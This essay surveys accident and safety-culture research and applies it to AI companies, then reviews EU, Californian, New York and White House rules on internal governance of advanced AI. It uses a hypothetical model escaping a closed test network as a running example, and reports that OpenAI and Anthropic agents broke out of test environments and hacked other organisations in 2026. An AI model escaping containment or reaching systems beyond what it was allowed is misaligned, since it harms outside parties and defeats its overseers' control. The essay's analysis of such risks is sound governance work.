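The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Some engineers had known about the weakness for years, so the sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain why NASA launched anyway.

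Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the decision to launch back to 1981, when engineers found heat damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely and each joint had a second ring as a backup, so after some analysis the engineers judged the risk acceptable. Later damage looked normal by comparison, and when worse damage appeared, they extended the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Her account is disturbing because most of the people in it reached the wrong conclusion gradually while following the rules, holding the required reviews and writing up their reasons.

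On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete. Thiokol's managers discussed the matter privately and withdrew the objection. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

The same drift could easily happen in the closed-network test described earlier. Suppose the model reaches an outside software library, nothing bad follows, and the team records the connection as harmless. When the model reaches a second outside server, the log already contains a precedent for treating such connections as harmless.

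Vaughan's explanation rests on one accident, which she studied knowing how it had ended. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gives it some support. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, until a strike fatally damaged Columbia's wing. But both accidents happened at the same agency. Organisations that tolerate small deviations for decades without a disaster are rarely studied, so nobody knows how many there are.

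### Reason, Westrum and the handling of bad news

In his 1997 book on organisational accidents, the British psychologist James Reason argued that a safe organisation has an "informed culture", in which the people in charge know the current technical, human and organisational weaknesses of their system. Much of that knowledge has to come from staff reporting their own mistakes, which they will not do if they expect punishment. A complete amnesty would not work either, because staff lose faith in a system that excuses recklessness.

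Reason's solution was a "just culture", in which organisations punish sabotage and reckless risk-taking but not honest error. One test he recommended is to ask whether other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same position. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next accident.

The test of whether others would have acted the same way can be hard to apply. Kroll and colleagues regard the operator in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. Many others in the same job might also have grown inattentive. But looking at a phone is also a choice, and a fair inquiry would have to find out how common it was among Uber's operators and whether anyone at the company had checked.

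Reason is better known for the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues object that the model assumes failures are random. A single deadline may weaken the engineers' work, the risk team's review and the audit at the same time, so the three layers can provide much less protection than they would if they failed independently.

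Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle bad news. In a "pathological" organisation, leaders treat information as a source of power and punish people who report problems. A "bureaucratic" organisation has official channels, and problems that do not fit them are not dealt with. A "generative" organisation looks for problems and trains people to report them.

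Westrum's types are more useful for asking questions about a company than for classifying it, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 illustrates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond portfolio. In response, it changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. The bank plainly did not respond to the warning as it should have, but these facts do not settle whether its culture was pathological or bureaucratic.

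### How confidential reporting works in aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in making these ideas routine. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

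The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports as a neutral party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works much as it did then:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an incident on a form that carries their name and contact details on a separate strip.
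2. NASA's analysts, who are experienced aviation people, read the report and may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes details that could identify anyone.
4. The analysts send urgent hazards to the FAA or to whoever can fix them, and add the anonymous report to a public database.

In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. This rule is close to Reason's idea of a just culture.

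The reports help identify hazards, but they are a poor measure of how common those hazards are because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more. It is also hard to tell how many crashes the system has prevented, since radar, training and cockpit warnings improved over the same decades.

An AI version could copy the neutral recipient and the public database fairly easily. The waiver would be harder to copy. It is valuable to pilots because it protects their licences, but most AI engineers have no licence and worry instead about their job, their shares or a confidentiality agreement. A regulator cannot waive an employer's penalties, so engineers would probably need legal protection against retaliation as well.

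### Normal accidents and high reliability

Better reporting helps only if an organisation can prevent the accidents it learns about. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that it always can. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) began from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A cooling pump failed, maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup supply closed, and a relief valve then stuck open. The control panel light for that valve went out when the system sent the signal to close it, whether or not it had closed. The operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

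Each of these faults was minor, but the combination was very hard to foresee. Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways that designers and operators cannot fully anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

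A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" ran complex, dangerous operations with unusually few serious accidents. Their staff treated small irregularities as warnings, and authority could pass to whoever was closest to the problem. In one much-repeated story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the seaman's superiors commended him the next day.

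In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fitted the evidence better. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which appeared to support high reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives, some of which the safety systems had helped to cause. His work is a good reason to be careful when a company cites a clean record.

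The engineer Nancy Leveson takes a position between the two, which Kroll and colleagues follow. An added control can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, including managers and regulators, and keep checking it against that model. It is likely to add risk if they add it as an afterthought and the system then changes. Redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot arise is better still. For the network test, that would mean running the model on machines with no physical route to the internet instead of adding another filter to a connection that nobody needs.

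### What the surveys measure

These case studies can't show how much difference culture makes on average. To estimate that, psychologists survey employees about the priority safety gets at work, a measure called safety climate. The results matter for AI because the EU's code of practice calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture and outside reviewers already score them on it, so someone has to decide what to measure.

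*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from workplaces such as factories, hospitals, mines and oil platforms. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other.

| Relationship with a better safety climate | Individual workers | Whole groups |
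|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | .49 | .51 |
| Accidents and injuries | −.14 | −.39 |

People who think their workplace takes safety seriously tend to behave more safely, and groups that share this view have fewer injuries. Differences in this view account for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups, but only 2% between individuals. Part of this gap may arise because injuries are so rare for any one person that there is little variation to explain. The link with behaviour was somewhat stronger for voluntary acts, such as helping to improve safety, than for following compulsory rules. That would matter at an AI company, where nobody has yet written rules for many of the situations that staff will meet.

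The behaviour figures may be inflated, because workers supplied 92% of the measures of behaviour and injury in the individual-level studies, and a cheerful employee may have rated both the company and their own conduct too highly. However, when Christian and colleagues compared sources, the link between group climate and injuries was stronger in medical and official records (−.42) than in workers' own reports (−.21). Only two samples used workers' own reports, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

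Most of the 90 studies also measured climate and injuries at about the same time, so it is unclear which caused which. A poor climate may lead to injuries, but workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will also rate the company lower. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the studies by whether climate or injuries came first. Group climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −.24, and injuries predicted later group climate slightly better, at −.29. The difference is too small to matter much, particularly as an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the opposite pattern. Each seems to affect the other, and a study that surveys workers after injuries have happened will probably exaggerate the effect of climate.

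Safety climate predicted injuries less well the longer researchers counted them, so an AI company should not put much trust in last year's survey. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the most dependable predictor, at −.30. Many questionnaires also asked how risky the job was, which inflated the results, because jobs such as roofing are dangerous even in companies with a good safety culture. The injury data are also poor, and a company can have an excellent record because its staff are afraid to report injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus.

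### Zohar's experiments with supervisors

Experiments test causation more directly. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, thought that workers learn a company's real priorities from what their immediate supervisor talks about. If a supervisor asks about output ten times a day and about safety once a month, workers would learn that output comes first, even if the official policy is to put safety first.

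Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried to get supervisors to talk about safety more often. Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about recent conversations with their supervisor, and each week told the supervisor how often safety had come up. Section managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that they cared about the result. Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more, while those in the comparison groups did not change. In the feedback groups, minor injuries also fell, safety climate scores improved, and more workers wore earplugs. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, described three similar interventions.

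A later version, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014), randomly assigned supervisors to receive feedback or not. Seven to nine workers per supervisor reported how far recent conversations had combined safety with productivity. Supervisors in the experimental group had two individual feedback sessions during a 12-week programme, and the researchers surveyed workers eight weeks before and eight weeks after it. Each condition had 14 work groups, and graduate students ran the sessions using simple bar graphs (Zohar, 2014).

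Safety climate, teamwork and safety audit scores improved in the experimental groups and stayed the same in the control groups. The audit scores are the most convincing evidence, because the two experts who carried out the audits did not know which groups had received feedback. The results for workers' own reports of safe behaviour were less clear, because these improved in the control groups too. Zohar attributed this unexpected result to the way the project was run. Being asked about safety may be enough to change how people behave, or at least how they answer.

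These measures cost little and have real effects, and an AI company could copy them. It could ask engineers every two weeks what their manager had said about safety and about the release date, and show the manager the result. But the evidence is thin. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, count only a handful of intervention studies, most of them directed at supervisors. Eight weeks is also a short time to see whether supervisors return to their old habits.

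### From minor injuries to severe accidents

The worst risks from AI would be more like the Chernobyl disaster than like routine safety lapses, and the surveys and experiments provide very little evidence about accidents of that kind. Suppose that none of Zohar and Polachek's 14 experimental groups had a disaster in the 20 weeks from the start of the programme to the final survey, a combined total of about five and a half years of observation. A standard statistical rule divides three by this total to estimate the highest yearly rate reasonably consistent with seeing no disasters. This gives a little over one disaster every two years in each group, which is far higher than any factory could accept. To detect a change in the rate of accidents that happen once in a thousand years, researchers would need to follow thousands of groups for a long time.

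The meta-analyses have the same limitation. Beus and colleagues found only two results that related a group's safety climate to later injuries and counted only the more serious ones, which US employers must record. The correlation averaged −.08, compared with −.24 in studies that also counted minor injuries. With so few groups, the true figure could be much higher or lower, and even these injuries are far less serious than an explosion.

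Minor and severe accidents may also have different causes. Handrails and safety boots, for example, prevent falls but have no effect on the pressure in an oil well. Beus (2019) notes that people have blamed poor safety climate for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Before the Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people, the rate of personal injuries had been falling, and an independent panel found that BP had mistaken this for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, executives were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

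An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by counting what is easy to count. A fall in rude or biased answers may mean that the company takes problems seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could escape from a test network. The workplace studies suggest that managers' behaviour affects whether staff speak up and follow precautions, and the disaster investigations suggest that severe accidents often involve warnings that nobody acted on. Improving managers' behaviour plausibly makes severe accidents less likely, but no study has measured whether it does.

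### Six unlearned lessons for AI

Kroll and colleagues draw on disaster investigations to argue that most of the hazards in famous disasters were known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They identify six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned.

| Lesson | Earlier cases | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat scores on tests for bias or toxicity as proof of safety |
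| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies talk of a race and turn trial versions into infrastructure |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms or send it to lawyers and publicists |
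| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies add filters to a model in place of governing the whole system |
| Organisations pass responsibility down | Uber, Air France flight 447 | Providers leave users to catch the errors |

An AI program that selected patients for extra medical care caused harm even though it predicted costs as its developers intended. They used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed that cost was a poor measure of illness.

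Some of the older cases are less persuasive. The US Navy cut safety work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return the submarine to service sooner, and it sank in 1968, but investigators have never settled why. At Boeing, commercial pressure is only part of the explanation, because the company's own employees also did much of the certification on the regulator's behalf. All six lessons come from organisations that had a disaster. Many other companies rush their work and dislike bad news without having a fatal accident, so a study of disasters alone cannot show how much these habits raise the risk. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that, although an accident proves a failure, the absence of accidents does not prove safety.

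### Whether a company can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something AI companies can introduce. They borrow the point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers think of culture as an operating system they can install. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects whether a junior pilot feels able to overrule a captain, but whether the pilot prevails depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept the consequences.

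The same doubt applies to individual practices. A company might appoint a critic to argue against every release, but in experiments with teams, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. The critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Documentation can help people think through a risk or become a time-consuming formality. A meeting where people can object is not enough either, since engineers objected to the Challenger launch in a meeting and it still went ahead.

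Zohar's results conflict with this less than they seem to. Two short conversations with a supervisor improved a safety climate within months, but his experiments did not change who held power or what the company paid people for. They changed what supervisors talked about. They also took place in industrial workplaces, where everyone already agreed that injuries were bad and roughly how to avoid them. Similar feedback can make safety easier to discuss at an AI company, but it is unlikely to outweigh a bonus scheme that rewards early release.

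### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Kroll and colleagues also severely criticise people who study whether future AI could cause a global catastrophe. They accuse this community of treating AI as so new that older ideas about safety do not apply, and of settling on a narrow set of technical solutions. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that do not yet exist, because these questions draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems now. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also draws on Leveson's work to make a related criticism of technical AI safety. But it notes that the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by many governments, itself points to system safety as a way of combining engineering with organisational measures.

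Research on catastrophic AI risk also draws on studies of accidents and safety in other fields. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, starts from hazard analysis and system safety, and cites Leveson's critique of theories of both normal accidents and high reliability. A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside has a chapter on organisational failures, with the Challenger disaster as its opening example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the study that introduced risk assessment into the regulation of US nuclear reactors, and a review of how several industries argue that their systems are safe.

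Safety engineering offers a strong argument for studying the risks of future AI systems before those systems exist. Nuclear engineers, for example, could study meltdowns before one had happened. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* cites a 1984 study of aircraft procurement to support the claim that engineers make about three quarters of the decisions critical to safety early in development. If that is even roughly true of AI, most of the important choices will have been made by the time a dangerous system exists.

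Work that cites Leveson does not necessarily follow her approach. Kroll and colleagues are right that much technical work tests or adjusts a model without asking who decides what to do with the results. A warning about a dangerous capability is useless if the company releases the model regardless. This problem is the same whether the feared harm is an unfair medical decision or a catastrophe, so the two camps have more reason to cooperate than their language suggests. They still disagree about which harms deserve the most attention, and accident research cannot settle that disagreement.

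### Where the comparison with nuclear power and aviation breaks down

David Manheim listed many of the obstacles in a 2023 paper, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, and summarised it in a forum post, *Safety culture for AI is important*. He believes most safety measures turn into box-ticking without people who care about safety, as they did when car companies cheated on emissions tests. But he thinks AI lacks several conditions that helped other industries.

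A safety culture is easier to build when people agree about the danger and are personally exposed to it. Everyone at a nuclear plant knows what a meltdown is, while colleagues at an AI company may disagree about whether the worst risk is discrimination, cyberattacks or loss of control, or whether the risk exists at all. A pilot who ignores a warning may die in the crash, but Manheim points out that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. AI companies also took their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that value speed.

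Chernobyl and Boeing both kept operating despite safety problems, so Manheim is too kind to the older industries when he writes that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals understand that everything stops when there is a safety problem. He contrasts them with AI companies, which he says do not put safety before profit. According to Kroll and colleagues, nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance changed when they recognised that their survival depended on safety. After Three Mile Island, for example, US nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed them all. An AI company may instead expect to gain customers from a rival's accident, so AI companies are unlikely to cooperate in this way unless regulators penalise the whole industry for one firm's failure.

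Rapid change also makes it harder for AI companies to learn from experience. A reactor can run for decades, so its operators have time to learn its peculiarities and write checklists for them. Frontier AI companies replace their models several times a year, and a technical lesson from one model may not apply to the next. Lessons about people last longer. If an operator hesitated to stop a test because a manager had complained about the previous delay, replacing the model will not remove that hesitation.

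Manheim doubts that checklists and exercises aimed at current risks can sustain a safety culture in AI, and suggests risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kroll and colleagues add the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why, and failures that operators introduce deliberately to practise recovery. For the network test, a manager could stage a false escape one night, without warning the operator on duty, to check that the alert arrives and the stop button works. If the operator stopped a valuable run for what turned out to be an exercise, the rest of the team would learn more from the manager's reaction the next morning than from the safety policy.

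## What laws and official agreements require of internal governance

Laws can require a company to name the person responsible for a test, report serious failures and leave its employees free to raise the alarm, but they cannot make a manager react well when an operator stops a valuable test unnecessarily. The European Union, California and New York have written requirements of this kind for the most advanced AI models, and in September 2026 six American companies made similar promises to the White House. These texts set out what companies must do or have promised to do, but they are not evidence that companies do it.

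### The four responsibilities in the EU code of practice

The most detailed text is a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risks" from the most capable models. According to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, companies must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

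Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers who manages these risks. It names four responsibilities and describes who should hold each one in a large company:

| Responsibility | Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
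| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, monitor their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones |

The last three correspond to the three lines model, with the board above them. Companies must divide the responsibilities between the board, the executives, the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external auditors, in a way that suits their structure. A company that follows the arrangement in the right-hand column of the table counts as having met this part of the code. A company may use another arrangement, but must be ready to justify it. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member.

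The strictest rule in that arrangement bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. In the closed-network test described earlier, the head of research would be responsible for the risk that the model escapes, and someone with no stake in the results would check on them. Commitment 8 does not give that second person the power to stop the test. Elsewhere in the code, companies promise to proceed only when they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves.

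The code also requires companies to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is sensible to include because safety testers often need the same scarce chips as the researchers whose models they test. The requirement partly addresses "nominal responsibility", in which a person holds a duty only on paper. However, the code sets no minimum, so a company with two overworked testers can argue that two are appropriate.

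The wording of Commitment 8 evidently left companies with questions. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret it. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities, which most needed clarification, and turns them into a detailed checklist.

### Signs of a healthy risk culture

Commitment 8 also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", and gives seven examples of what one looks like:

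1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks or shading their assessments.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
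6. The company reminds workers every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The list is better than most descriptions of safety culture because an outsider could check much of it. The third sign covers pay, which Zohar's experiments with supervisors did not change. The fourth is a safety climate survey. The fifth is as hard to interpret as the number of incident reports in aviation.

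None of the seven examples is compulsory on its own, because the code joins them with "and/or". This matters most for the last one, since under the code sacking a whistleblower is a sign of a poor risk culture, and an employee who wants the job back has to rely on other laws.

### Reporting incidents under the code

Companies that sign the code also agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow, and the final report is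 due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

If a model escaped from the network test and broke into another firm's server, the company would probably have five days to report it. If the model reached the server and did nothing, the event would be a near miss, which the company does not have to report separately. The AI Office receives data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its framework, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but the company makes that assessment itself. Deviations that look harmless, like those that preceded the Challenger accident, could therefore accumulate without any regulator hearing of them.

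Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives some encouragement to report, but far less than American pilots get, because the code does not waive any penalty for those who report.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms whose models are unlikely to pose systemic risks, so the safety and security chapter may not require anything of them yet.

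Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He has a point on internal governance. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not mention board committees or chief risk officers. Meta has the same four duties as its competitors, but it may organise itself as it likes if it can satisfy the Commission without following the code.

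Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork, but the Commission can still reject the argument. CSET describes a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves this presumption for formal European standards and only allows companies to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. This reading is closer to the wording of the Act.

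### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. Companies have another year to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

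The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic then drew particular scrutiny because their AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act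 Newsletter #115*).

By 6 December the European Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

Lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that it covers a model's whole life cycle, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Neither company meant to run such a test, but their models acted on real systems, so both sides have an argument. The code is clearer, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development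 too. But the code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a company for governing a product badly, but not for governing its earlier tests badly.

Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A small team can read what companies send it, but would struggle to verify whether a chief risk officer is independent.

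### Quality management under Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act applies to companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Each supplier must run a quality management system of written policies, procedures and instructions for matters such as testing, data, risk management and incident reports. The last of the system's 13 elements is an accountability framework that sets out what management and other staff are responsible for in the other 12.

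For the hiring platform described at the start, the framework would have to settle whether the data scientists or the human resources department must deal with unfair results. Article 17 does not prescribe the answer, nor does it require a single owner, an independent checker or a board committee. Small suppliers can do less than large ones. A responsibility matrix could satisfy the article if it covered every element.

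The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring platform, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their main point of contact.

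### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it.

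SB 53 has nothing comparable to the EU code's list of roles, but it does require a company to follow the framework it publishes. A company that promises regular internal audits therefore has to carry them out, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But this requirement has little effect on a company whose framework promises little. A company can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

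Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so a model's escape from the network test into another firm's server would usually fall outside it, unless someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. The same escape would probably have to be reported to the EU within five days. But California also asks large developers for regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally, which could reveal problems with testing before anyone gets hurt.

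New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but this applies only to events that meet the act's definition of an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

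Congress has passed no equivalent federal law. The news outlet Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), including one that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Protection for employees who raise concerns

SB 53's most specific rules on internal governance are in its section on whistleblowers. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for an executive to keep a problem from the board.

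The law also forbids retaliation against these employees and voids any contract term that would stop them from going to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if their concern involves a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who notices a gap in the network barriers while repairing something else might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a member of the safety team might struggle to show that the gap could have led to a catastrophe.

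The amended RAISE Act has no comparable section, but New York's general labour law protects workers, including former employees and independent contractors, who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and makes employers prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. The code's drafters still saw gaps in the protection and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, which has since opened one. But many employees of the leading companies work in California, and a European court could do little to get them their jobs back.

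All these protections apply after a conflict has arisen between an employee and an employer. They make it safer to report a danger, but an engineer who expects to win a lawsuit in three years may still keep quiet. The rule that reports must reach the directors may therefore matter more than the right to sue.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

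1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

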